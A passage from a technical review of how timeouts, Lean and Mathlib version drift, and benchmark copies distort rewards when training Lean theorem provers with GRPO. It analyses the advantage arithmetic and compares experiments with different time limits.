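Ammanamanchi and colleagues classify this kind of problem as maintenance decay. A benchmark written for one version can stop compiling within months, and a quick repair may change what a problem means. Both miniF2F and ProofNet were written for Lean 3, so using them with Lean 4 required a full translation, and several groups made their own.

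For miniF2F alone, the audit lists five widely used copies: the original release, one that accompanied a paper on drafting and sketching proofs, a Lean 4 translation by Kaiyu Yang, one from the developers of Kimina-Prover, and one from the company Harmonic. The copies divide the problems differently, and their maintainers have corrected different errors, often without recording the changes. Researchers often don't report which copy they used.

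The number of problems in a benchmark can also vary. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count 371 in ProofNet, while Zhang and colleagues count 374, perhaps because they worked from different copies. A score therefore depends on the copy of the benchmark as well as the version of Lean. Gu and colleagues' result shows that the Lean version alone could explain why one paper reports 80% on miniF2F and another reports 90% with the same model.

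### Learning from an old library

A language model learns Mathlib's names and conventions from the proofs in its training data. Zhang and colleagues warn that models fine-tuned on such data tend to refer to objects that have since been renamed, reorganised or deprecated. If reinforcement learning then uses a newer version of Mathlib, proofs with these outdated references get a reward of 0, although they would have passed under the version the model learned from.

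Errors caused by a library change don't average out the way unstable verdicts do. If a model habitually writes `div_le_iff` and the harness uses a Mathlib version without that name, every attempt containing it fails. Training then makes the name less likely, which is useful if the goal is proofs for the new version. But because the reward is the same for an outdated name and a bad idea, training also makes the surrounding proof less likely, including a sound decision to clear the denominator first.

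A reward of 0 doesn't indicate what the model should have written instead. The model can learn `div_le_iff₀` from rewards only if it happens to produce that name in an attempt that passes. It is unlikely to produce a name that never appeared in its training data, so it may instead learn to avoid the lemma and use a slower tactic such as `nlinarith`.

Supplying version information in the prompt can help a little. Lu and colleagues gave models advice on shortening PutnamBench proofs, filtered to techniques known to work under the target version. One of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, had a training cutoff before all three versions tested. With the filtered advice, it shortened proofs by 30.3% instead of 27.6% under version 4.22.0, and by 29.0% instead of 27.1% under 4.16.0. Under 4.14.0 it did slightly worse with the advice, possibly because few techniques passed the filter. The models only rewrote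 existing proofs, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same help would improve new ones.

Training and testing on the same old version avoids the mismatch, but the model learns a library that other people have stopped using. Milikic and colleagues' October 2026 paper uses Lean 4.15.0, which was by then 21 months old. They chose it to match an existing set of proofs, and changing versions would have required rechecking all 4.84 million programs in their training data. At their benchmark pipeline's speed of 0.835 programs per second, that would take about 67 days.

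Their learned evaluators, which predict whether Lean will accept a proof, are tied to the same version because they were trained on its verdicts and receive the program's text but no version number. If a lab upgraded Lean and kept the old evaluators, they would presumably still accept proofs that use names the new library had deleted.

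## How often is a correct proof denied its reward, and what does that do to one training update?

Measuring how often correct proofs lose their reward requires checking rejected proofs again. Milikic and colleagues did this for timeouts by raising the limit from 60 to 600 seconds. Their audit covers 24,576 rollouts, as many as their prover writes in 24 training steps.

### What happened to 24,576 rollouts

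| Outcome | Rollouts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid within 60 seconds | about 15,010 | 61.1% |
| Invalid within 60 seconds | about 8,479 | 34.5% |
| Timed out, then valid within 600 seconds | 463 | 1.9% |
| Timed out, then invalid within 600 seconds | 334 | 1.4% |
| Timed out both times | 73 | 0.3% |
| No Lean code to check | 217 | 0.9% |

The counts in the top two rows are approximate because they come from a rounded percentage: 63.9% of the 23,489 original verdicts were valid.

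With the longer limit, the checker reached a verdict on 797 of the 870 proofs that had timed out, and 58.1% of those 797 were valid. Among proofs that finished in time, 63.9% were valid, so a timeout was only weak evidence that a proof was wrong. Scoring every timeout as a failure would give the wrong result for more than half of the 797 proofs.

The share of known correct proofs that lost their reward is

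$$\frac{463}{15{,}010+463}\approx 3.0\%$$

If the 73 unsettled proofs were all correct too, the share would be 536 out of 15,546, or 3.4%.

An average batch of 1,024 rollouts therefore contained about 19 correct proofs that received no reward because of the time limit. The paper doesn't report how they were spread over the 128 problems in a batch. They could have affected about 19 problems if each proof was for a different one, or only two or three if they included all eight attempts at each problem affected.

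### Correct proofs among the "invalid"

The true loss may be higher than 3.0%, because the audit rechecked only the timeouts. Some of the 8,479 proofs that Lean rejected within 60 seconds may also have been correct, such as any that ran out of heartbeats or used a lemma name from another version of Mathlib.

Nobody has counted how many of the 8,479 were correct. The share of correct proofs without a reward would rise from 3.0% to 3.5% if 1% of them were, and to 5.6% if 5% were.

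Even the 334 timeouts that the recheck found invalid could include correct proofs. The recheck raised the time limit, but a search that runs for several minutes may well run out of heartbeats. Whether this happened depends on the heartbeat limit during training, which the paper doesn't state.

This prover probably lost few rewards to version drift, because the group had first trained it on correct proofs from data sets that they checked under Lean 4.15.0, the version they also used for rewards. A lab that took a public prover written for Lean 4.9 and trained it further under a newer version would probably lose more of them.

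### 418 timeouts in 81,660 proofs

When the same group collected its benchmark, 418 of 81,660 candidate proofs (0.5%) timed out, compared with 3.5% in the audit. About 30,700 of the candidates were valid, so even if all 418 that timed out were correct, they would make up only 1.3% of all correct proofs.

The benchmark's longer limit of 180 seconds per command surely explains part of the difference, but the proofs also came from different provers working on different problems. The benchmark's heartbeat limit may also have stopped some long searches before they reached the time limit, and those would count as invalid proofs instead of timeouts.

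### One missing reward in a group of eight

GRPO compares each rollout with the others on the same problem, so the damage from a missing reward depends on how the rest of the group did. If c of n rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the advantage formula gives

$$A_{\text{rewarded}}=\sqrt{\frac{n-c}{c}},\qquad A_{\text{unrewarded}}=-\sqrt{\frac{c}{n-c}}$$

Suppose all eight proofs of an easy theorem are correct. With accurate rewards, every proof's reward equals the group's average and every advantage is 0, so the theorem has no effect on the update. If one proof times out, the mean reward is 7/8 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the timed-out proof gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the other seven gets +0.38. The update then trains the model to avoid one correct proof and prefer the other seven, only because Lean took too long to check that one.

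On a hard theorem, this error can remove the training signal entirely. If one proof of the eight is correct, it should get an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong proof should get −0.38. But if the correct proof times out, all eight rewards are 0 and so are all eight advantages, so the update doesn't reinforce a proof that the model rarely finds.

The table shows what a single timeout does in other groups. In each case, one of the correct proofs times out.

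| Correct proofs out of 8 | Timed-out proof: deserved | Timed-out proof: received | Other correct proofs: deserved | Other correct proofs: received | Wrong proofs: deserved | Wrong proofs: received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | −2.65 | 0 | +0.38 | – | – |
| 7 | +0.38 | −1.73 | +0.38 | +0.58 | −2.65 | −1.73 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −0.77 | +1.00 | +1.29 | −1.00 | −0.77 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.38 | +1.73 | +2.65 | −0.58 | −0.38 |
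| 1 | +2.65 | 0 | – | – | −0.38 | 0 |

These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by eight. Software that divides by seven gives values slightly smaller in magnitude, such as −2.47 instead of −2.65.

The timed-out proof loses most at the two ends of the table, where the theorem is very easy or very hard for the model. Wrong proofs benefit in every group that contains them, because a missing reward lowers the average they are compared with.

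GRPO applies the advantage to every token of the proof, including the sound opening steps. The separate tactic scores that Kim and Yun use can add to the penalty. In their main experiments, a tactic in a failed proof scores −0.05 before the first error and −0.1 from there on, and the trainer then subtracts the group's average reward. If seven of eight proofs passed and the eighth ran out of heartbeats, the first token of each tactic in the eighth would get −0.93 or −0.98 on top of the −2.65.

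Denying a single correct proof its reward has little effect in Milikic and colleagues' setup, because they average over all 1,024 rollouts in a batch and use a small learning rate. The lasting effect depends on whether errors in later batches push the model in the same direction.

### A penalty of 0.02

Milikic and colleagues list a penalty of 0.02 for a timeout. Normalisation can make this penalty as large as any other signal, even though it is small next to a reward of 1.

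In the hard theorem example, seven proofs are wrong and the one correct proof times out. If the trainer subtracts the penalty from the reward before normalising, the rewards are seven zeros and one −0.02. Their standard deviation is only 0.0066, so normalising gives the timed-out proof an advantage of −2.65 and each wrong proof +0.38. The update then trains the model away from the correct proof and towards the wrong ones, whereas without the penalty the model would have learned nothing from this group.

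A penalty of 0.5 or 0.0001 would give the same figures, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size. This doesn't hold if the penalty is tiny compared with the constant that most programs add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by 0. The paper doesn't describe how its trainer combines the penalty with the reward, so the problem may not have occurred in its runs. It goes away if the trainer leaves timeouts out of the group average or doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

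### If the missing rewards were random

Imagine a harness that loses each correct proof's reward with probability ρ, regardless of what the proof contains. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, analyse this kind of error together with false acceptances. If false acceptances never occur, their result reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R \mid R^*]=(1-\rho)\,R^*$$

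where R* is the reward that the proof deserves and R̃ is the reward it receives. Every correct proof is worth 1 − ρ on average, and every wrong one is still worth 0.

If a method uses these rewards as they are, its updates would on average still move the model in the right direction, but they would be smaller by a fraction ρ. When ρ is 3%, this is about the same as lowering the learning rate by 3%. Trainers usually also add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Missing rewards do not shrink this penalty, so it would count for about 3% more relative to the rewards.

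GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Cai and colleagues prove that the subtraction preserves the expected direction of the update, and they treat the division as an approximation. When rewards are 1 or 0 and correct proofs lose their rewards at random, the division also preserves the expected direction for each problem and changes only the size of the step. This is because the other seven rewards in a group of eight contain no information about the text of the eighth proof, so receiving a reward raises a proof's advantage by the same average amount whatever the proof says.

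With groups of eight, if 3% of correct proofs randomly lose their reward, the expected training step shrinks by about 3% for a problem the model solves half the time, 6% for one it solves 90% of the time, and 7% for one it solves 99% of the time. Random loss of rewards therefore shifts a little weight away from easy problems, which seems harmless and might even be useful.

The individual errors in the table still occur and make the update noisier, but they cancel out in the long run, so they leave the model with no lasting bias. If the checker rejects one proof by chance in a group of eight correct ones, that proof gets −2.65, but next time the checker will reject a different one.

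Random loss at this rate also rarely removes every reward from a group that contains a correct proof of a hard theorem. If the model solves a theorem in 2% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains at least one correct proof 14.9% of the time. When 3% of correct proofs go unrewarded, the group contains at least one rewarded proof 14.5% of the time.

Correct proofs receive an average reward of 0.97, but raising the reward for each accepted proof to 1/0.97 to compensate has no effect in GRPO. The standard deviation grows by the same factor, so the advantages don't change. Cai and colleagues give a general version of this argument and apply their corrections without normalising over the current group.

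### A time limit puts a price on slow proofs

Whether a correct proof times out depends on how long it takes to check. With a 60-second limit, a proof that takes two seconds essentially never loses its reward, and one that takes two minutes always does. The 3.0% figure is an average over proofs with loss rates near 0 and others with loss rates near 1.

Write y for a proof, R*(y) for the reward it deserves, and s(y) for the chance that Lean finishes checking it before the limit. The model's average reward is then

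$$J_{\text{limit}}=\mathbb{E}\big[R^*(y)\,s(y)\big]=P(\text{correct and checked in time})$$

whereas the intended objective is J, the probability of being correct. The difference between them acts as a price. A correct proof with a 31% chance of finishing in time is worth 0.31, as if the trainer had charged it 0.69 for being slow.

Denying reward to correct proofs can change which kind of proof the model learns to write. Suppose the model can either call `nlinarith` once or write out the steps for some family of inequalities. The `nlinarith` proofs are correct 60% of the time and the written-out proofs 40%. The written-out proofs take five seconds to check. As in the earlier calculation, checking times have a standard deviation of four seconds and the limit is 60 seconds.

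| Average time of an `nlinarith` proof | Chance of finishing in time | Reward per `nlinarith` attempt | Reward per written-out attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 s | 97.7% | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 56 s | 84.1% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 60 s | 50.0% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 62 s | 30.9% | 0.19 | 0.40 |

Training favours `nlinarith` as long as proofs that use it take less than about 58 seconds on average. Above that, training favours written-out proofs, and a model that switches to them completely will be correct 40% of the time instead of 60%. The training curve still shows an improvement, because the model's average reward rises as it switches.

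The time limit generally doesn't reward faster proofs. A proof that takes 50 seconds earns almost as much as one that takes five. The reward drops noticeably only within a few seconds of the limit, and where it drops also depends on the machine.

Some bias towards fast proofs may be desirable, because they take less compute to check and benchmarks also have time limits. Kim and Yun suggest that some of their shorter limits worked well because discarding very complex proofs steers their model towards concise, standard ones that carry over better to new theorems. They did not test this explanation separately.

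The difference between random and systematic loss also appears in the direction of the update. Let G stand for the change to the model that would most increase the probability of writing the proof y, and let s̄ be the average of s over the model's correct proofs. Before any normalisation, the expected update is

$$\nabla J_{\text{limit}}=\bar s\,\nabla J+P(\text{correct})\,\operatorname{Cov}\big(s,G\mid \text{correct}\big)$$

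The s̄∇J term is the right update made slightly smaller, as with random loss. The covariance term would be 0 if checking time were unrelated to the proof's wording, but with a time limit it isn't, because the tokens that name a slow tactic also make the check slow. Cai and colleagues derive a similar term for their own method and warn that it may matter when surface features of a text predict the checker's errors.

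Unstable verdicts are usually systematic errors, even though chance decides each run, because slow proofs lose their reward more often than fast ones. Over many batches, the model learns this difference.

Timeouts, like version failures, can cluster on particular theorems. If all the correct proofs in a group need the same slow search, they may all lose their reward, and this can happen again whenever the theorem comes up.

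### A price on names and idioms

Version drift works the same way, with s(y) equal to 0 for a correct proof that the harness's version of Mathlib no longer accepts and 1 for every other correct proof. Training then maximises the probability that a proof is both correct and compatible with that version.

Suppose all eight proofs in a group are mathematically correct, but six cite `div_le_iff`, a name Mathlib has deleted. The other two use `nlinarith`, and each gets an advantage of +1.73, while each of the six gets −0.58. The update pushes the model towards `nlinarith`, which could later run into the time limit.

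If all eight cite the old name, every advantage is 0, and repeating the group with the same result teaches the model nothing.

### Evidence from checkers of final answers

Most research on missing rewards concerns problems written in ordinary mathematical language, where a program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. These programs reject correct answers far more often than Lean times out on correct proofs. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models reassess about 226,000 rejected answers, and both judged 38.5% of them correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. The comparable figure in the Lean audit is 5.0%, or 463 of the 9,349 rollouts that contained code and earned no reward.

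The usual causes were natural language in an answer and differences in formatting or notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. Like timeouts, these errors depend on the text, so a model can learn to avoid them. But a model can usually change the format of an answer without changing its reasoning, while avoiding a timeout may require a different proof.

Xu and colleagues also measured how many groups lost their signal. Early in training, the answer checker found no correct rollout for 50% of the problems, compared with 35% when language models judged the answers. So for about 15% of problems, the model had found a correct answer at least once, but the update treated the problem as unsolved. Selecting training problems with low measured success rates probably favoured those whose answers were hard to check. Timeouts could have a similar effect only if they cluster on hard theorems,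 because the random loss calculated above makes very few solved theorems look unsolved.

The paper also has a theorem about learning speed, which it measures by how far a training step moves the model's probabilities. The paper concludes that accurate rewards always move them further than rewards with false negatives do, but this doesn't hold for every update. In the group of eight correct proofs, accurate rewards produce no movement and a single timeout produces some, all of it unwanted, so a larger movement isn't always better. The theorem also assumes that accurate rewards raise the success rate at every step, which doesn't always happen in real training runs.

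Evidence is mixed on whether restoring the missing rewards produces a better model. Xu and colleagues trained each of two models twice on problems known to produce false negatives, once with their answer checker alone and once with a small language model that reconsidered the checker's rejections. Adding the small model raised scores on a benchmark of hard-to-check answers from 58.6% to 68.7% for one model and from 62.7% to 69.1% for the other. It raised their averages on the three standard benchmarks by only 0.2 and 1.6 points, respectively.

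Cai and colleagues used the same small language model to reconsider about one rejection in ten. Restoring rewards this way, with no other correction, lowered the average score of three of their four models by 1.5 to 1.8 points and raised the fourth by 0.4. The language model may have accepted some wrong answers, which would offset part of the benefit. Their experiments with artificial errors don't isolate the effect of missing rewards, because they also include rewards for wrong answers.

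The theory behind their corrections assumes that every correct answer has the same chance of rejection and that, among correct answers, rejection is unrelated to the text. They acknowledge that real checkers can violate both assumptions. Lean timeouts and failures caused by version drift violate both. In the Lean data, the failures that come closest to meeting the assumptions may be the 89 benchmark candidates, about 0.1% of the total, for which the checking software failed for some reason other than a timeout. Even among these, a proof that needs a lot of memory may be more likely to crash its worker.

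## What have training runs with different time limits shown?

Calculating how a missing reward changes a single update doesn't show how good the model will be after thousands of updates. Two groups have measured the longer-term effect by training copies of one prover under different time limits. Milikic and colleagues found that a limit of 13 seconds per proof produced a weaker prover than 60 seconds. Kim and Yun tried 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds and got their best overall results with 15.

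### 60 seconds against 13

Milikic and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter prover in two runs that differed only in the time limit for earning a reward. Each run went once through the same set of about 21,800 problems, in about 170 training steps.

The group then tested the models on all 488 miniF2F problems and allowed 180 seconds to check each proof. For each model, they ran the pass@1 test five times and the pass@32 test three times. The table gives the average and standard deviation across these repeats.

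| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 53.8 ± 0.6% | 72.8 ± 0.3% | – |
| After GRPO, 60-second limit | 62.4 ± 0.6% | 71.3 ± 0.8% | 1,050 s |
| After GRPO, 13-second limit | 59.8 ± 0.6% | 69.7 ± 1.1% | 720 s |

Both runs raised the prover's success rate on a single attempt, by 8.6 points with the 60-second limit and 6.0 with the 13-second limit. But both reduced the number of problems it could solve in 32 attempts. The starting model solved about 355 of the 488, the 60-second model about 7 fewer and the 13-second model about 15 fewer.

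The 2.6-point gap at pass@1 is about seven times its standard error, so luck in the tests is very unlikely to explain it. The 1.6-point gap at pass@32 is much weaker evidence because it is only about twice its standard error, with three tests per model.

Neither calculation accounts for random variation between training runs, because the group trained only one model under each limit. They did repeat one run that used a different reward scheme, and the two models differed by 0.5 points at pass@1 and 0.3 at pass@32. If runs with a plain time limit vary as little, the limit probably caused most of the 2.6-point gap, but one repeated run is weak evidence that they do.

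The paper doesn't report how many proofs timed out under the 13-second limit, but its other figures imply an upper limit. Scoring a batch took about 90 seconds with 64 workers, or 5,760 seconds of worker time. Each timeout takes 13 seconds, so on average at most 443 of the 1,024 proofs in a batch (43%) can have timed out. The real share may have been far lower, and some of those proofs were surely wrong anyway. The result therefore can't be used to calculate how many points are lost for each percent of correct proofs that lose their reward.

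Both runs applied a penalty of 0.02 for a timeout. A shorter limit causes more timeouts, so the model trained with the 13-second limit presumably received more penalties as well as fewer rewards. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

The comparison also holds the number of training steps fixed, but the 13-second run took about 34 hours and the 60-second run about 50. Both runs improved pass@1 by between 0.17 and 0.18 points per hour. With another 16 hours, the 13-second run could have completed about 80 more steps. Those steps might have closed the gap at pass@1, although gains usually slow as training goes on and the model would have been seeing the same problems for a second time. There is less reason to expect the gap to close at pass@32, where it was twice as large.

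### 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds

Kim and Yun trained STP-Lean, an existing prover with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples. The model made four attempts at each theorem, writing at most 1,024 tokens of Lean code without first reasoning in ordinary language. The runs used the combined reward for tactics and whole proofs. The example prompts switch off Lean's general heartbeat limit.

Kim and Yun compare scores for time limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The 5-second limit did much worse than the other three, because even fairly simple proofs often took longer than that and too few attempts earned a reward. The 15-second limit gave the best overall balance, and limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes beat 30.

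A group of only four attempts makes a very short limit especially harmful. Suppose that the model proves a theorem in half of its attempts, and that 30% of its correct proofs finish in time. Each attempt then has a 15% chance of a reward. Whole-proof rewards affect the update only if they differ within the group, and the chance of this is

$$1-0.15^4-0.85^4\approx 0.48$$

Without timeouts it would be 0.88. With eight attempts, as in Milikic and colleagues' runs, the same loss of rewards would lower the chance from 0.99 to 0.73. (The 30% is invented, and the calculation assumes that attempts time out independently.)

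Choosing a 15-second limit over a 30-second one is harder to justify. The main run, which used 15 seconds, gives an idea of how large the effects of training were in this setup.

| Test | Before training | Whole-proof reward only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, pass@32 | 55.9 ± 0.2% | 55.7 ± 1.0% | 57.1 ± 0.8% |
| miniF2F, pass@64 | 56.7 ± 0.2% | 57.9 ± 0.5% | 59.2 ± 0.5% |
| ProofNet, pass@32 | 17.2 ± 0.0% | 17.4 ± 0.6% | 18.6 ± 0.3% |
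| ProofNet, pass@64 | 19.1 ± 0.4% | 19.0 ± 0.3% | 19.0 ± 0.3% |

Kim and Yun tested on the 244 problems in miniF2F's test set. Training with the combined reward added 1.2 percentage points at pass@32, or about three problems, and 2.5 at pass@64, or about six. If the 30-second model scored anywhere between the untrained model and the 15-second one, the choice of limit changed the result by at most six problems. Kim and Yun don't mention repeating any of the training runs, so a difference of that size could easily come from chance. The poor result at 5 seconds is more convincing, because it has an obvious cause and the models trained with the three longer limits all did much better.

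### Why the two studies point in different directions

Both studies found that a time limit can be too short, but they differ on whether around 15 seconds is long enough. The results do not strictly contradict each other, because Milikic and colleagues tested nothing between 13 and 60 seconds, and Kim and Yun tested nothing above 30. For several reasons, a limit of around 15 seconds might also be long enough for one prover and not for the other.

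| | Milikic and colleagues | Kim and Yun |
|---|---|---|
| Limits compared | 13 s and 60 s | 5, 10, 15 and 30 s |
| Longest output in training | 30,720 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Attempts per problem | 8 | 4 |
| Score for a timeout | No reward, penalty of 0.02 | 0 for the proof and for its tactics |
| Final test | All 488 miniF2F problems | miniF2F and ProofNet test sets |
| Time limit in the final test | 180 s | Not stated |

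The most important difference seems to be output length. One prover can write only 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room for a long argument with many separate steps to check, while the other can write up to 30,720. A 15-second limit might therefore cut off very few of the first prover's correct proofs but a good many of the second's. A table of checking times for each prover's correct proofs would settle this, but neither paper has one.

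Problem difficulty could have the same effect. Milikic and colleagues' prover appears to be the stronger of the two, with a pass@32 of 72.8% before GRPO against 55.9% for STP-Lean, although they tested on a larger set of miniF2F problems. A stronger prover solves harder problems, whose proofs tend to use more heartbeats. More of its correct proofs would then need between 13 and 60 seconds, and a short limit would deny it rewards for the hardest problems it can solve.

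The limits aren't comparable in seconds, because checking times depend on the machine and its load. Milikic and colleagues ran 64 checks at once. Kim and Yun don't describe the processors that ran Lean or how many proofs they checked at a time.

The studies also score timeouts differently. Milikic and colleagues' penalty presumably makes a timeout slightly worse than an ordinary wrong proof. Kim and Yun's scheme makes it slightly better, because each tactic scores 0 when a proof times out but −0.05 or −0.1 when Lean rejects the proof. A shorter limit therefore adds penalties in Milikic and colleagues' study, but in Kim and Yun's it removes them from slow proofs that Lean would have rejected.

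Finally, the time limit used in testing may favour some models over others. Milikic and colleagues gave every model 180 seconds per proof in the final test, so having learned to write fast proofs gave a model almost no advantage. If Kim and Yun kept a 15-second limit in their tests, a model trained with that limit would have had an advantage over one trained with a 30-second limit.

### Do short limits teach concise proofs?

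Kim and Yun suspect that short limits favour concise proofs, which then generalise better. This does not appear to hold for provers in general, since Milikic and colleagues' 13-second model did worse on miniF2F than their 60-second model.

The 13-second model scored lower than the 60-second model on both pass@1 and pass@32, so the shorter limit seems to have made the prover worse overall. If the limit had instead made it more reliable but less varied, by teaching it a few standard kinds of proof well while it forgot the unusual ones, pass@1 should have risen as pass@32 fell. The gap between the two scores would then have been smaller for the 13-second model, but it was 9.9 points, compared with 8.9 for the 60-second model.

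The explanation may still be right for STP-Lean, but the model may merely have learned to write shorter proofs. The 1,024-token cap applied in the final test as well as in training, and any proof that ran past it was cut off and failed, even if its mathematics was sound. Shorter proofs would fail this way less often, which would raise the score even if the model were no better at proving new theorems.

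The time limit restricts how long Lean takes to check a proof, not how long the proof is, and a long proof can be much quicker to check than a short one, as in Lu and colleagues' example. So a tighter limit could just as well teach a model to write longer proofs with more explicit steps.

Kim and Yun plot the maximum response length during training under each limit. This is weak evidence about style, because one unusually long attempt sets the maximum and no attempt can exceed 1,024 tokens. Better evidence would come from sampling proofs of the same theorems from the models trained with 15-second and 30-second limits, checking them all under a generous time limit, and comparing the average length and checking time of the correct ones.

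### What training changed in the proofs

Without such a comparison, the evidence on proof style comes mostly from reports on training runs with a single time limit or an unstated one. It covers length and variety reasonably well, but it covers tactics only through examples and hardly covers checking time.

Average length seems to change little. In Kim and Yun's 15-second runs, it stayed stable whether the reward came from whole proofs, tactics or both. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the company Kuaishou, reports a slight increase and attributes it to the training method, DAPO, a variant of GRPO that weights tokens differently. The increase would then be a side effect of the formula, unrelated to what Lean accepted or rejected. The paper's measure of length also includes the model's reasoning in ordinary language, so it is weak evidence about the length of the Lean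 proofs themselves.

*Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same company, found that two versions of GRPO that treat length differently behaved almost identically. The researchers suggest this may be because a model's correct and incorrect attempts at formal proofs differ little in length. If so, rewarding correct proofs would put little pressure on length in either direction. The researchers give no measurements of the lengths.

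None of the four papers counts how often a model used `nlinarith`, `omega` or `aesop` before and after training. Kim and Yun do print some proofs in full. One pair concerns a problem from the 1960 International Mathematical Olympiad, in which the model has to show, among other things, that x is less than 45/8. To prove this, the starting model rewrote a hypothesis and called `nlinarith` without any hints, and Lean reported an error. The trained model assumed the opposite, named that assumption `hge`, and made this call:

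```lean
nlinarith [sq_sqrt (show 0 ≤ 1 + 2 * x from by linarith), hge]
```

The first hint supplies the fact that the square of √(1 + 2x) is 1 + 2x, and the second supplies the assumption that x is at least 45/8. With these, `nlinarith` found the contradiction. Each model called `nlinarith` three times in its proof, so in this example training taught the model to use a computationally heavy tactic better rather than to avoid it.

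In another example, the trained model still chose a tactic that couldn't work. The problem, from the 2019 Olympiad, asks for every function on the integers that satisfies a certain equation. The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and called `omega`, which can't reason about an unknown function however long it runs. Kim and Yun describe their examples as anecdotal, and two or three proofs can't establish that the model's behavior changed in general.

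One rough measure of variety in a prover's proofs is how many more problems it solves when it gets more attempts. If training leaves a model writing nearly the same proof every time, further attempts add little.

| Prover and test | Attempts | Extra points before training | Extra points after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milikic and colleagues, 60 s, miniF2F | 1 to 32 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Milikic and colleagues, 13 s, miniF2F | 1 to 32 | 19.0 | 9.9 |
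| Kim and Yun, STP-Lean, miniF2F | 32 to 64 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Kim and Yun, STP-Lean, ProofNet | 32 to 64 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, miniF2F | 32 to 128 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, from Goedel-Prover, miniF2F | 32 to 128 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The rows cover different ranges of attempts, so only the last two columns of each row are comparable. Milikic and colleagues also sampled more conservatively for pass@1 than for pass@32, which affects the size of their gaps.

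Milikic and colleagues consider their result consistent with distribution sharpening, in which GRPO raises the probability of proofs the model already finds at the expense of rarer ones. The other rows do not show this pattern. Kim and Yun's figures rise on one benchmark and fall on the other, with each change equivalent to only a few problems. In the *Leanabell-Prover* runs, extra attempts still helped after training, and pass@32 rose by 1.7 and 1.6 points. Those runs also gave a timeout the same reward as any other failure, so training on Lean's verdicts does not always lower pass@32, even under that rule.

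The choice of problems may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues trained only on theorems that the model had solved in between 2 and 16 of 32 attempts, which excluded those it could already solve more than half the time. How much a prover has already learned also seems to matter. When Ji and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to two provers, the pass@32 of one rose from 63.1% to 65.5%, but that of the other, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, stayed at 75.6%. They think earlier training had already brought out most of what the second model could do.

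Another sign of narrowing is a fall in entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Ji and colleagues saw entropy decline slowly, without a collapse. In Kim and Yun's experiments it ended lowest with the combined reward, which also gave the best scores in most tests. Entropy can also fall because a model has learned which tactic works. Zhang and colleagues had taught their model to reread its proofs and abandon failing approaches, but saw these habits weaken during reinforcement learning.

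The only measurement of checking time is indirect and comes from the run that combined Lean's verdicts with a learned predictor. Milikic and colleagues recorded the share of proofs that Lean had finished checking by the time the predictor was done. It was 42.8% at steps 25 and 125 and 43.7% at step 250, so the proofs don't seem to have become much faster to check. But a slow proof could still earn a reward if the predictor accepted it. A plain time limit would put more pressure on the model to write proofs that check quickly, and nobody has published the same figures for a run that used one.

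### Library versions and unstable verdicts

None of these experiments isolates the effect of version drift or of unstable verdicts. Milikic and colleagues rechecked finished proofs under two versions of Lean, but they didn't train a model under each. None of the four papers compares training with a checker that gives repeatable verdicts to training with one whose verdicts sometimes change. Predictions about how either kind of error affects training are still based on calculations like those in the previous section and on experiments outside formal proof.

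Kim and Yun's printed proofs show how library drift could go unnoticed. Both proofs of the 1960 problem cite close relatives of `div_le_iff`, which Mathlib has since replaced. Kim and Yun used Lean 4.9.0-rc1 for all their experiments, so training did not penalize the model for using such names, and their tests could not have revealed its dependence on them.

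## How can these errors be reduced, and what does each remedy cost?

The simplest remedy for a timeout is to check the proof again with a longer time limit. Lean must still accept the proof, so the second check can't reward a wrong one. In the audit by Milikic and colleagues, raising the limit from 60 to 600 seconds recovered 463 correct proofs, or about 19 per training step. A longer time limit doesn't help when Lean rejected a proof because it ran out of heartbeats or cited a deleted lemma.

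The main drawback of rechecking timed-out proofs is the delay. About 36 proofs time out in an average step, so 64 workers could recheck them all at once. But about three would still be running after 600 seconds, so a typical step would take 1,650 seconds instead of 1,050. A second limit of 180 seconds would add at most three minutes, though the audit doesn't report how many of the 463 proofs would finish in that time.

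The trainer could avoid the wait by running the second checks while the model writes its next batch. Writing proofs and updating the model take about 630 seconds per step, and the Lean workers are idle during that time. The late rewards would apply to proofs from a slightly older version of the model. Asynchronous training methods, such as the variant of GRPO that Gu and colleagues used, generally tolerate some delay.

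### Letting heartbeats decide

A harness can make verdicts steadier by setting the heartbeat limit low enough, and the time limit high enough, that slow proofs nearly always reach the heartbeat limit first. Suppose Lean allows 200,000 heartbeats per command and uses at least 2,000 per second even on a busy machine (an invented rate). A slow command then reaches the heartbeat limit within 100 seconds, so a time limit of 150 seconds per command would rarely stop it first.

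Limiting proofs by heartbeats instead of seconds removes most of the instability that comes from machine load. Some remains because heartbeat counts vary slightly, `bv_decide` has its own limit in seconds, and the count can miss work on other threads. Gu and colleagues switched off parallel elaboration when they measured heartbeats, and a harness could do the same. It would probably lose little speed if other proofs already keep every core busy.

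Under a heartbeat limit, correct proofs that need a lot of computation still get no reward, but they fail consistently. The harness also has to stop the model from raising the limit in its own proof and read each error message to distinguish a heartbeat timeout from a mistake. The drawback is that a command that uses few heartbeats per second can now occupy a worker for 150 seconds instead of 60.

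### Fewer workers and faster checks

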